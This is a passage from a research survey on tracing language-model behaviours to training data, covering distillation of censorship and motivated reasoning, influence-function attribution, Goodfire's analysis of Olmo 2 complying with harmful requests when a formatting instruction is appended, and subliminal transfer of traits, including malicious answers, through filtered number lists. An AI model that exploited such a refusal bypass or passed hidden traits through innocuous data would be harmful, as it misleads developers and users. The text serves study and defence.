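The range of prompts seems to me the more likely explanation. Financial reasoning exercises probably contain little that is sensitive for China, but the replication's 20,000 rollouts contained almost nothing sensitive for China either. Those rollouts covered every kind of request, including many that could reveal a teacher's attitude to authority or controversy. A financial exercise such as calculating a bond's yield is unlikely to reveal that attitude.

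Finance isn't inherently a safe subject for training data. In other experiments, training a model on only 200 dry economics questions with left-leaning or right-leaning answers shifted its politics on unrelated topics. DeepSeek's financial reasoning, though, presumably had no such slant.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) adds another reason to expect mixed results. It compares broad abilities with narrow habits that need a trigger, such as refusing a request whenever a secret phrase appears. The teachers refused almost every time they saw the trigger, but students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this habit. Students inherited considerably more when trained on the teacher's *logits*, the scores a model converts into probabilities for every possible next token. Censorship triggered only by questions about China resembles such a habit, and a financial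 data set probably contains few triggers. But the replication's data contained hardly any either, so a lack of triggers can't fully explain the results.

The CTGT result supports the narrow conclusion that a company distilling financial reasoning into a capable, finished assistant probably doesn't import the teacher's politics, but it doesn't show that a censored teacher is safe for general training. To help settle this, someone could train GPT-OSS-120B on DeepSeek's answers to Olmo's general prompts, train the Llama base model on the financial answers, and run the matched questions on both. The questions, controls and scoring code are public. According to CTGT's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, the company has released the weights of its 20-billion-parameter student but offers the 120-billion one only through a website, so outsiders can question the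 model behind the main result but can't inspect its weights or retrain it.

### Habits the teacher learned through reinforcement learning

Many developers fine-tune a student on the outputs of a teacher that has been through reinforcement learning, hoping to get its abilities without paying for that stage. The student may also pick up side effects of that stage, such as *motivated reasoning*, in which a model that has been rewarded for breaking a rule invents plausible justifications for doing so. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (November 2026), koghuashvili tested whether a student can learn this from examples alone.

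The design is a neat small version of the retraining test. One teacher was the ordinary Qwen3.5 9B. The other was a variant of the same model that training had taught to prefer gambles and that sometimes rationalised its choices. Each teacher answered three sets of prompts:

- dilemmas between a gamble and a guaranteed outcome, where either choice was allowed
- dilemmas where a rule required the guaranteed outcome
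- a mixture of 90 per cent everyday tasks and 10 per cent dilemmas with the same rule.

This gave six Qwen students, with the ordinary teacher as the control for the altered one. Students of the altered teacher also became motivated reasoners. This could happen even when they had trained only on dilemmas where either choice was allowed, so no training answer broke a rule and a filter for violations would have removed nothing.

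Subliminal learning might explain the Qwen students' result, because they had the same starting weights as their teacher. However, koghuashvili also found the effect in Gemma 4 12B and in a Llama model previously distilled from DeepSeek R1, which makes that explanation less likely. For tracing, this means a habit can come directly from harmless-looking demonstrations but originate in a reward in someone else's training run.

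### A minimum design

These experiments suggest what a small but convincing retraining test should contain. The investigator chooses a suspect teacher that has the habit, a control teacher that lacks it, and a group of prompts that might carry it, and then compares six versions of the student:

| Version of the student | Purpose |
|---|---|
| No further training (the floor) | Shows how much of the habit the student already had |
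| Suspect teacher answers every prompt | Shows the habit to be explained |
| Control teacher answers every prompt | Separates the teacher's effect from the effect of fine-tuning in general |
| Control teacher answers the chosen group, suspect teacher the rest | Tests whether replacing those answers removes the habit |
| Control teacher answers an equal number of random prompts, suspect teacher the rest | Shows whether the chosen group matters more than any other |
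| Chosen group deleted, suspect teacher answers the rest | Shows whether filtering would be enough |

Before any training, the investigator should check that the test can detect the habit. In the open replication, the researcher tried to include date confusion but found no case of it in 704 responses from eight possible teachers. The test then found none in three newer Gemini models either, so the researcher couldn't tell whether the habit was absent or the test was too weak, and sensibly dropped date confusion from the study. The student must also be able to carry out the behaviour. After training on Gemma's answers, Llama 3.2 3B had a blackmail rate of at most 3 per cent, but nearly half of its responses were gibberish, so the low rate is no evidence for or against inheritance.

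Each trained version needs several runs with different random seeds, which change the order of the data and, under LoRA, the starting values of the added weights. In the replication, three Nemotron students trained on identical data had blackmail rates between 21 and 31 per cent. With 150 responses from each student, sampling error is about 7 percentage points either way, so much of that spread may be sampling error rather than a real difference between the students. Three seeds with 150 responses each are enough to distinguish a rate of 26 per cent from 9 per cent, but not from 22 per cent.

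The cost is modest for a small student. In the replication, generating 20,000 answers with Gemma 3 27B cost about $3, and one pass of LoRA training on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model cost about $30. At those prices, training five versions with three seeds each takes 15 runs and costs about $450, and two sets of answers add about $6. Using AI judges to sort the prompts and score the responses costs extra, and larger students such as Nemotron cost more. Results from small LoRA runs may not hold for full fine-tuning at a commercial scale.

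In all these experiments the replacement answers came from other models. The results therefore show which model a habit came from, but not whether a student taught by people would have had it too. Testing that requires replacement answers written by people. Having people answer 10,000 prompts would be expensive, but the Gemini experiments changed a student's behaviour by replacing 540 answers, which a small team of writers could produce.

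## Scoring individual training examples for their influence

A retraining test measures the effect of only one group of examples, so an investigator who has to guess which group matters may need many runs. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours just to confirm its findings by retraining. An investigator can use less compute by calculating an *influence score* for every training example, which estimates how much that example changed a chosen behaviour, and retraining only to check the highest-scoring examples.

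Some methods calculate the scores from gradients, which describe how training on an example changes the weights. Others use activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads the example.

### The influence function

Influence functions estimate how the finished model would differ if one example had counted slightly more in training. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers adapted them to neural networks in 2017.

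Write θ for the model's weights, L(z, θ) for the loss on an example z, and N for the number of examples. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. If z gets a small extra weight ε, training instead minimises

(1/N) Σ L(zⱼ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. At a minimum the total gradient is zero, so the new weights θ(ε) satisfy

(1/N) Σ ∇L(zⱼ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

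Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here H is the *Hessian*, a matrix that records the curvature of the average loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. The last ingredient is a number f(θ) that measures the behaviour. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, use the average log-probability that the model gives to a set of responses showing the behaviour. By the chain rule, the influence of z on f is

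I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. Training on z moves the weights against the gradient of its loss. The inverse curvature H⁻¹ shrinks that movement in directions where it would sharply raise the loss on the other examples. The gradient of f then converts the movement into a change in behaviour. A positive score predicts that giving z more weight in training would strengthen the behaviour. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the predicted change in f is −I(z)/N.

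Suppose, in an invented example, that a model has two weights and 100 training examples, and that f measures neutrality on immigration. Let ∇f = (2, 1), so raising either weight makes the model more neutral. The loss curves eight times as sharply along the first weight as along the second, so H has 8 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and H⁻¹ has 1/8 and 1. For an example A whose loss gradient is (−3, 0),

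I(A) = −[2 × 1/8 × (−3) + 1 × 1 × 0] = 0.75

| Example | Loss gradient | Score without curvature | Score with curvature | Predicted change in f if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−3, 0) | 6 | 0.75 | −0.0075 |
| B | (0, −2) | 2 | 2 | −0.02 |
| C | (1, 1) | −3 | −1.25 | +0.0125 |

A looks three times as influential as B when the curvature is ignored, but B ranks first once it is included, because the other examples constrain the first weight so tightly that removing A would barely move it. Removing B would lower the log-probability of a neutral answer by 0.02, which is a drop of about 2 per cent in the probability. Removing C would make the model slightly more neutral.

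The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop training large models well before that. Researchers therefore add a constant to the curvature so that it can be inverted, but the score then no longer estimates exactly the effect of removing the example.

### Approximations for large models

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store. EK-FAC, the usual approximation, ignores curvature between layers. Within a layer, it treats the curvature as the product of two much smaller matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, this replaces 281 trillion entries with about 34 million. The E refers to a final step that corrects the scale of the curvature in each direction. K-FAC is the same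 method without this step.

TracIn, from 2020, drops the curvature and follows the course of training instead. One training step on z with learning rate η moves the weights by −η∇L(z, θ). If V is a set of responses that show the behaviour, this step lowers the loss on V by about η∇L(z, θ) · ∇L(V, θ). Adding up these reductions over a set of saved checkpoints τ gives the formula used by Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*:

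TracIn(z) = Σ η_τ ∇L(z, θ_τ) · ∇L(V, θ_τ)

If the learning rate is 0.1 and the dot product for example A is 6 at an early checkpoint and 1 at a later one, when the model has mostly learned A, then A's score is (0.1 × 6) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.7. TracIn assumes that a handful of checkpoints represents the whole run, but it doesn't assume that training reached a minimum.

LESS is a variant of TracIn for fine-tuning that needs less compute. It approximates the same sum using only LoRA weights, and rescales each gradient the way Adam, the most common training algorithm, rescales its steps. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* adapts LESS to DPO. The researchers trained LoRA weights on a random 5 per cent of the preference pairs, calculated the gradient of the DPO loss for every pair at several checkpoints, and compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves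 dot products.

### Scoring by activations

Goodfire's own method needs no gradients. The researchers run a prompt and response through the model and average the activations at one layer, which turns the response into a single vector a(x, y). They then calculate two differences, both with the checkpoint from before DPO:

behaviour vector = a(x, response after DPO) − a(x, response before DPO)

datapoint vector = a(x, preferred response) − a(x, rejected response)

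The first vector describes how the model's behaviour changed, and the second describes what a preference pair rewards. The preference pair's score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

The method builds on *persona vectors*, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. To find one, researchers subtract the average activations of responses without the trait from those of responses with it. They then score a training example by how much further its response y lies along the direction v than the response y′ that the model would have written itself:

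v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) derives this score from an influence function. The paper starts with an influence function, also called Concept Influence, in which f is the activation along v rather than the probability of particular words. This reduces to the persona-vector score if we treat the curvature as the same in every direction, ignore how each text's activations depend on the weights, and assume that training on an example moves the activations from the model's own response towards the example's. The *vector filter* simplifies the score further by dropping y′ and using v · a(x, y) alone. It can give a high score to text that the model would have written anyway and so has little to learn from.

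Scoring 1,000 examples took the vector filter 57 seconds, the persona-vector score 142 and Concept Influence 1,170, not counting the time to estimate the curvature. To compare accuracy, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of harmless examples and bad ones, such as bad medical advice or faulty mathematics, then removed the top-ranked examples and retrained. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions throughout. The two faster scores also did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the faulty mathematics.

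A direction may also capture a value better than a sample answer does. When a model gave violent advice about revenge that happened to mention identity checks and privacy law, ordinary influence functions picked out training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence instead picked out data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

In a more realistic test, Kowal and colleagues used OpenAssistant, a dataset in which volunteers wrote the replies. Training on all of its English conversations raised a model's "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 per cent that the vector filter ranked safest gave a score of 0.8, and the model followed instructions just as well.

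### Harmful compliance in Olmo 2

Goodfire's main study examines a fault that nobody deliberately introduced. Before DPO, Olmo 2 7B refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the original request but complied 95 per cent of the time when the user added "(no more than 50 words)". Adding an instruction about length, tone or format to other harmful requests had a similar effect, which was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

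To build the behaviour vector, the researchers had xAI's Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests and added formatting instructions to them. They kept the 150 requests that produced a harmful answer only when DPO was combined with a formatting instruction, and averaged their behaviour vectors. To check the average vector, they added it to the earlier checkpoint's activations while it answered. The model began to comply with harmful requests, but only those that included a formatting instruction, so the vector had captured this particular fault.

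The DPO data contained 378,000 pairs of responses written by twenty language models and graded by GPT-4o. Each pair matched the best-graded response to a prompt, which was marked as preferred, with a random other response, which was marked as rejected. In the five top-ranked pairs, the preferred response was crude or explicit, often about a real person or a television character, and the rejected one was a refusal. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the preferred response was the refusal. Some pairs therefore trained the model to comply and others trained it to refuse, depending on which response GPT-4o had graded highest.

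The researchers changed the data in three ways, retrained from the earlier checkpoint each time, and tested the results on 120 requests from real conversations.

| Change to the DPO data | Fall in harmful responses | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more needless refusals |
| Swap the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% | Slightly more needless refusals, slightly worse mathematics |
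| Drop every pair involving the four worst of the 20 models | 84% | No significant change in mathematics |

Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by LESS or by an AI judge also helped, but not as much as using the activation scores. When the researchers removed far fewer pairs, LESS and the AI judge did better than the activation scores.

Once the behaviour vector existed, scoring the whole dataset took 12 hours on an H100 GPU and cost about $30. LESS cost about $320, and the AI judge, GPT-5-mini, about $500. The $30 doesn't include the search for the 150 requests, which involved generating and grading 3.2 million responses. At the judge's price per response, the grading alone would cost about $2,100, though a smaller search might have worked. LESS also used the 150 requests, but the AI judge didn't, so it may be the cheapest of the three for a single question.

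The three changes provide different evidence for tracing. Removing the pairs estimates how much they contributed. Swapping the labels cancels GPT-4o's judgments but also trains the model to refuse, so the extra 15 points don't measure how much those judgments contributed. Dropping four models removes far more data. If all 20 models wrote equally often, about 37 per cent of the pairs, or some 140,000, would include at least one of the four. The 84 per cent should therefore be compared with the result of dropping four models at random.

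It is also unclear which four models were responsible. Goodfire ranked the pairs in four ways and, for each ranking, chose the four models with the largest share of their preferred responses among the top 3,000 pairs, which gave a different set each time. The most effective set came from a variant that compared each pair with the 150 behaviour vectors separately and kept the highest similarity. These results are good evidence that a limited part of the data caused much of the fault, but they only weakly implicate any particular teacher.

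### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Goodfire's later method starts from the data rather than from a known fault. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept. For each preference pair, the researchers record which features are active only in the preferred response and which only in the rejected one. They then group pairs on similar subjects and compare each group's average feature differences with those of all other pairs.

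Suppose, with invented numbers, that features associated with refusing average −0.40 among pairs about crime in fiction and −0.05 among other pairs. The difference of −0.35 predicts that training will make the model less likely to refuse requests about crime in fiction. The baseline is the other pairs rather than zero because preferred responses are often longer and so activate more features of every sort.

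The researchers tested the method by training Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3. Their predictions explained 90 per cent of the variation in how much each cluster of features changed. A second version, which predicts changes for particular kinds of prompt, explained 58 per cent. The test used prompts from Dolci, so accuracy on unfamiliar prompts could be lower.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that some of the roughly 260,000 pairs rewarded answers to dangerous requests presented as fiction. Others taught the model to add links, nearly all of them made up, to answers on sensitive subjects, or to praise users for nonsensical theories of physics. Standard tests of sycophancy had shown almost no change because the model flattered users only when they raised such theories.

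Finding a cause was easier than removing its effect. Penalizing the unwanted concept in the training reward restored refusals of harmful requests in several models, including Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B, while keeping much of the gain in general ability. But of four narrower habits, only made-up links fell by a statistically significant amount. Another of the four was a tendency toward a peculiar genre of fan fiction. DPO still strengthened this habit after Bhalla and colleagues deleted the matching preference pairs. They then found a much larger group of such stories in the supervised fine-tuning data. Ranking one stage's data can't reveal a source in another stage. Goodfire is building the method into a commercial product, so independent tests would be valuable.

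### From example scores to sources

An investigator with source labels can add up the scores by author. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes this approach for social reasoning: the researchers add influence estimates across documents to see which kinds of text matter most. The total and the average can point to different sources, as in this invented example, where f is again the log-probability of a neutral answer:

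| Source | Examples | Total score | Average score | Trained tokens | Score per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher model's demonstrations | 9,000 | 1,800 | 0.2 | 5,400,000 | 0.33 |
| Human demonstrations | 500 | 600 | 1.2 | 75,000 | 8.0 |

The teacher's demonstrations have the higher total score. Dividing each group's total by the 9,500 training examples gives the estimated effect of removing that group: f should fall by about 0.19 without the teacher's demonstrations and by about 0.06 without the human ones. This suggests that most of the neutrality came from the teacher. But the average score of the human examples is six times the teacher's, so a developer who wants a more neutral model would do better to collect more of them. Another 500 human examples would add about 0.06 to f, compared with 0.01 for another 500 from the teacher.

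The total of a source's influence scores is least reliable when the source is large, because an influence function estimates the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, and removing 95 per cent of the data is a large change. Adding up scores also ignores interactions between examples. Shapley values account for these interactions but require many training runs. Averaging the scores can hide strong effects, since a source with equal numbers of strongly positive and strongly negative examples can average zero.

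Some training programs weight every response equally, while others weight every token equally, which gives long responses more weight. Influence scores should use the same loss as training. A source's score per 1,000 trained tokens then shows whether the source is influential or just has long responses.

Some corrections for length create a new bias. Many researchers scale every gradient to norm 1 so that a few huge ones don't dominate. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, did this when tracing facts, and 22 per cent of the top-ranked sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They think the scaling gives too much weight to a single name in a very short text. Human demonstrations are often shorter than a chatbot's, so the same bias could make people look more influential than they were. Comparing sources only among responses of similar length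 avoids this bias.

Scores for preference data also need to account for the difference in length between the two responses. Otherwise, a pair can score highly because both the pair and the behaviour being traced involve longer answers. Ettinger and colleagues observed that the usual ways of building preference data favour long-winded answers, and took steps to counter this for Olmo 3 Instruct.

Cosine similarities shouldn't be added up, because they ignore the size of each difference and their sum doesn't predict a change in anything. Goodfire's alternative, the share of a source's examples that reach the top of the ranking, is more sensible. If a teacher wrote 2 per cent of the examples but 10 per cent of the top 3,000, its examples appear there five times as often as they would by chance.

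The investigator has to confirm whichever summary they use by retraining the model. One set of runs removes the source's highest-scoring examples, and a control set removes the same number of randomly chosen examples, matched for subject and length. If the disposition weakens equally in both sets, the scores were no better than random selection at finding the examples that influence it. Both sets need several random seeds, as in any retraining test.

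### How well the scores predict real effects

To test whether influence functions identify the right data, Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that teach a particular point of grammar or a fact. They checked how many of the ten top-ranked sentences came from the set they had removed. The best method scored 86 per cent for one grammatical construction but 30 per cent for another, and at most 35 per cent for facts. Many of the remaining sentences were related. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top ten under K-FAC mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris without France. On the construction where the influence functions did worst, BM25, an old search formula that matches words, scored 100 per cent.

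These tests don't concern values, but they suggest a precaution. Sindlinger and colleagues got their main results by subtracting a sentence's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one. For a question about immigration, an investigator could subtract an example's influence on a supportive answer from its influence on a neutral one. Otherwise an example may score highly just because it is about immigration.

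The most discouraging results come from Rosser and Lee of the MATS research programme. They fine-tuned the midtrained version of Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 of its SFT examples and studied seven behaviours, including a liberal lean, agreement with the Chinese government, presenting both sides and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with EK-FAC, activations, a *probe* (a simple classifier trained on activations) and an AI judge, then removed the highest-ranked 10 or 25 per cent and retrained.

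For nearly every behaviour except refusal, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2 per cent of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10 per cent of the data left the model just as likely to reassure users in those words. Removing all the bold formatting from the data didn't reduce the number of answers in which the model used bold.

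The methods did work, to varying degrees, when Rosser and Lee already knew which examples were harmful. They mixed 6,000 harmless conversations with 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice, which make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects too. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| How they chose the examples | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
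|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 97% | 0.0% |
| True source labels | 100% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC found slightly more of the bad advice than the activation method but left twice as much misbehaviour, so the examples in a bad source evidently don't all matter equally. The last row shows why good records are useful, since source labels would have let the developer find this source without scores.

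Rosser and Lee think most of the other behaviours were already present in the midtrained model, and that training on almost any assistant data brings them out. Training on coding problems alone also produced the liberal lean and the both-sides answers, which supports this view. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from the checkpoint before midtraining. Their model was a rough substitute for the published Olmo 3 model, giving a usable answer 49 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for Olmo 3 at the same stage. The resulting noise could have hidden some changes in behaviour.

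Even perfectly accurate scores would fail to identify the source of a habit if many different subsets of the examples were each enough to produce it. Leave-one-out has the same problem: it gives credit to neither of two redundant teachers. Suppose any 2,000 of a teacher's 10,000 demonstrations would make a student neutral. Removing any one demonstration would change nothing, so every example's true score would be zero. The teacher's total would also be zero, even though the neutrality came entirely from its demonstrations. Swapping the teacher's responses, as Google DeepMind did, avoids this problem.

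Methods also disagree about the same data. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Rankings agreed moderately among methods of the same kind, such as those based on gradients, but poorly between kinds. Benchmarks don't establish which methods to trust, since matching words beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses on others (*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, 2026). If two methods of different kinds identify the same source, that is better evidence than a high score from either one.

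### Replies to the criticism

Luo and colleagues argue that the scores may identify the right examples even when removing them does little. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer, in four open models. Deleting the highest- or lowest-scoring 2.5 per cent of the SFT examples, or doubling their weight, had weak and erratic effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in the same examples to abstain made the models abstain more, and rewriting them to answer made the models abstain less. Rewriting random examples had much smaller effects.

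This is good evidence that the scores can guide which examples to change, but weaker evidence that they can find the source of a behaviour. Training on a rewritten response teaches the model something new, so its success doesn't show that the model learned the old habit from the original response. Abstention is also close to refusal, the one behaviour that Rosser and Lee could filter out, so the result may not extend to political stances.

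A second reply is that the failures and successes involve different kinds of behaviour. The fault Goodfire studied was almost absent before DPO and depended on an unusual combination in the prompt. Most of the behaviours Rosser and Lee studied were broad habits that the model may already have had. On this view, which fits the evidence fairly well, scoring works when the training stage being examined created the behaviour and a small part of the data is responsible. An investigator can check the first condition with little work by measuring the behaviour in the checkpoint from before that stage. If the behaviour is already there, it will be more informative to score earlier data or change the teacher.

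### Reward models and reinforcement learning

Influence functions can also score the human judgements used to train a reward model. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained a small reward model on about 8,500 human choices between summaries. Removing the 10 per cent of choices that seemed most harmful raised its accuracy by 1.5 per cent compared with using all the data, but the gain was not statistically significant. Influence functions and plain gradient similarity largely agreed on the worst examples, but little better than chance on the best. They measured how well the reward model predicted people's choices but not which values it rewarded.

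Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset to rank, because the model keeps generating new rollouts. Shu and colleagues score each rollout by comparing its gradient with the gradient of a set of solutions that people prefer, and discard rollouts whose gradients point the other way. Their models generally reasoned better than models trained with PPO on every rollout. This shows that the scores are useful for choosing training data, but a model could improve even if the scores were poor at identifying which rollout caused a given behavior.

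Results were worse in a direct test by Nautiyal (2026), *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, which planted a behaviour with a known cause in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tried to trace it. Ranking training steps by gradient size, ignoring the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance and matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three runs. After Nautiyal controlled for how fluent the text was, the results for individual rollouts varied from run to run. An investigator should therefore compare any influence ranking with one based on gradient size alone, and repeat it over several runs. Even a reliable ranking would identify only text that the model wrote itself, so the investigator would still need to find out who or what had scored that text.

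## Traits passed on through data that never mentions them

An investigator who reads the training examples that most influenced a trait will sometimes find no visible sign of it. A student model can come to prefer owls after training only on lists of numbers, if its teacher had been instructed to love owls when it wrote them. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) named this effect, in which a teacher passes a trait to a student through data unrelated to the trait.

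### The number experiment

The basic experiment has five steps:

1. Researchers take a model and make a teacher from it, either by adding a system prompt such as "You love owls" or by fine-tuning it.
2. The teacher continues short lists of random numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, it might add 654, 823, 571 and so on.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the required format.
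4. A fresh copy of the original model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without the system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings and count how often it names the owl.

A control student trains on numbers from the same model without the owl prompt, because any training on numbers might change a model's answers about animals. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter in the original experiments removed 23 to 38 per cent of the replies, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the rest.

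Cloud and colleagues found the effect for several animals and trees, and also when they used computer code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. The effect's size varies widely. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) replicated it with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Their method raised the share of answers naming the wolf from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent but had no effect for dolphins.

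Harmful behaviour can pass to a student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that gave malicious answers. Scientific American reports that they also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The students still gave more unethical and dangerous answers. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment in which 29.55 per cent of a student's answers were malicious after it trained only on numbers.

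### Why imitation moves the whole model

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student and a teacher start from the same weights, one small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, can't move the student away from the teacher.

A simplified derivation, close to one by Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, shows why. Write θ₀ for the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ for the teacher's weights after it has acquired the trait. Let J(x) be the matrix that records how fast each output for an input x changes as each weight changes. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J(x)Δ. A student that minimises half the average squared difference takes its first step in the direction

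d = E[ J(x)ᵀ J(x) ] Δ

where E is the average over the training inputs. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own movement is

Δᵀd = E[ ‖J(x)Δ‖² ] ≥ 0

An average of squares can't be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction unless the teacher's change has no effect on its outputs for these inputs, which makes the overlap zero. If the teacher acquired its preference for owls through a small step that lowered some loss, a student step that overlaps with Δ lowers that loss too. This holds for any inputs x, including ones that never mention owls.

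Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, both starting at zero. Its liking for owls is w₂, and it writes the number 2w₁ + w₂. Raising w₂ to 0.1 produces a teacher that writes 0.1. A student that starts from zero and trains only to write 0.1 moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the number. It ends with w₁ = 0.04 and w₂ = 0.02, a fifth of the teacher's liking for owls. If the student's number were 2w₁ − w₂ instead, the same training would end with w₂ = −0.02, so its liking for owls would fall. Training on the number passes on the trait only if the student's weights affect the number in the same way as the teacher's.

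Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that has some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits. They then trained a student, which started from the same random weights as the teacher, only to match the teacher's extra outputs on inputs that contained no digits. The student still learned to classify digits well above chance.

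The theorem covers less than the language experiments do. Real students take hundreds of steps and learn from sampled text, not from the teacher's full outputs. A teacher with a system prompt also has the same weights as the student, so Δ is zero and the proof doesn't directly apply. The theorem doesn't predict how much of a trait will pass to the student. It also doesn't rule out transfer between models with different starting weights, since the proof assumes a shared start but the effect may not require one.

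### How numbers carry a preference

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed explanation. A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Blank and colleagues measured the average shift that a prompt such as "You love cats" causes in the teacher's activations, then compared it with the shift that training on numbers causes in the student's. The two shifts became more alike as training went on, while in control students their cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1.

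They then intervened on both the teacher and the student. Removing the vector while the prompted teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Adding the vector to a model with no prompt produced numbers that passed on the preference. Undoing the student's shift along its own learned vector removed more than half of the behaviour.

On this account, the vector changes the model's choice of numbers in meaningless ways specific to that model. The student learns to reproduce those choices by learning the vector, and so also picks up the preference for cats. The account also predicts which traits won't be passed on. Adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs didn't change the model's stated favourite, and training on numbers didn't pass on those preferences either.

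*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that students imitate a steering vector if researchers steered the teacher with one, but not if they prompted the teacher instead. This directly conflicts with Blank and colleagues' main finding. Their interventions are strong evidence for the models they tested, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, but the mechanism may differ in other models.

Liu and colleagues ask how such a faint signal adds up. For a prompt p and a reply r, they define the *preference gap* as

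G(p, r) = log P(r | trait prompt, p) − average of log P(r | neutral prompt, p)

A gap of 0.1 means that a list of numbers is about 11 per cent more likely when the model has the trait prompt. Individual gaps can be negative, but the expected gap over a teacher's own replies can't be, because the teacher samples from the distribution that the first term measures. On average, each list therefore pushes a student with the same weights slightly towards the trait, and the pushes accumulate if they outweigh the noise in training. Liu and colleagues call this *trait-direction drift*.

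For single examples, the gap correlated only weakly with the effect of one training step (0.05 to 0.27). When Liu and colleagues sorted the examples into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each for 200 steps, a group's average gap correlated strongly with the student's drift (0.77 to 0.85). An investigator would therefore learn very little from an influence score for one list of numbers, but a score for thousands of lists might be useful. Penalising movement along the trait's direction during training cut malicious answers from 29.55 to 6.45 per cent, which supports the drift account. However, this defence requires knowing the trait in advance.

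The two explanations are largely compatible. Liu and colleagues describe how the signal accumulates, and Blank and colleagues describe what the student has learned by the end.

### Whether LoRA causes the effect

Most of these experiments used LoRA. Nief and colleagues argued that the effect is an artefact of LoRA. They found that transfer was strongest at a middle rank, which was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. If they were right, subliminal learning would matter little to developers who fine-tune whole models.

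Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) contradict this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They point out that Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When they tuned the rate for each rank, transfer no longer peaked at middle ranks. It was strongest at rank 1 and fell as the rank rose.

The amount of data also mattered. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87 per cent of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3 per cent. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. High-rank students trained for 40 passes over 10,000 lists still showed less of the preference than students that had seen 25,800 different lists twice, so the number of different examples matters rather than the number of training steps.

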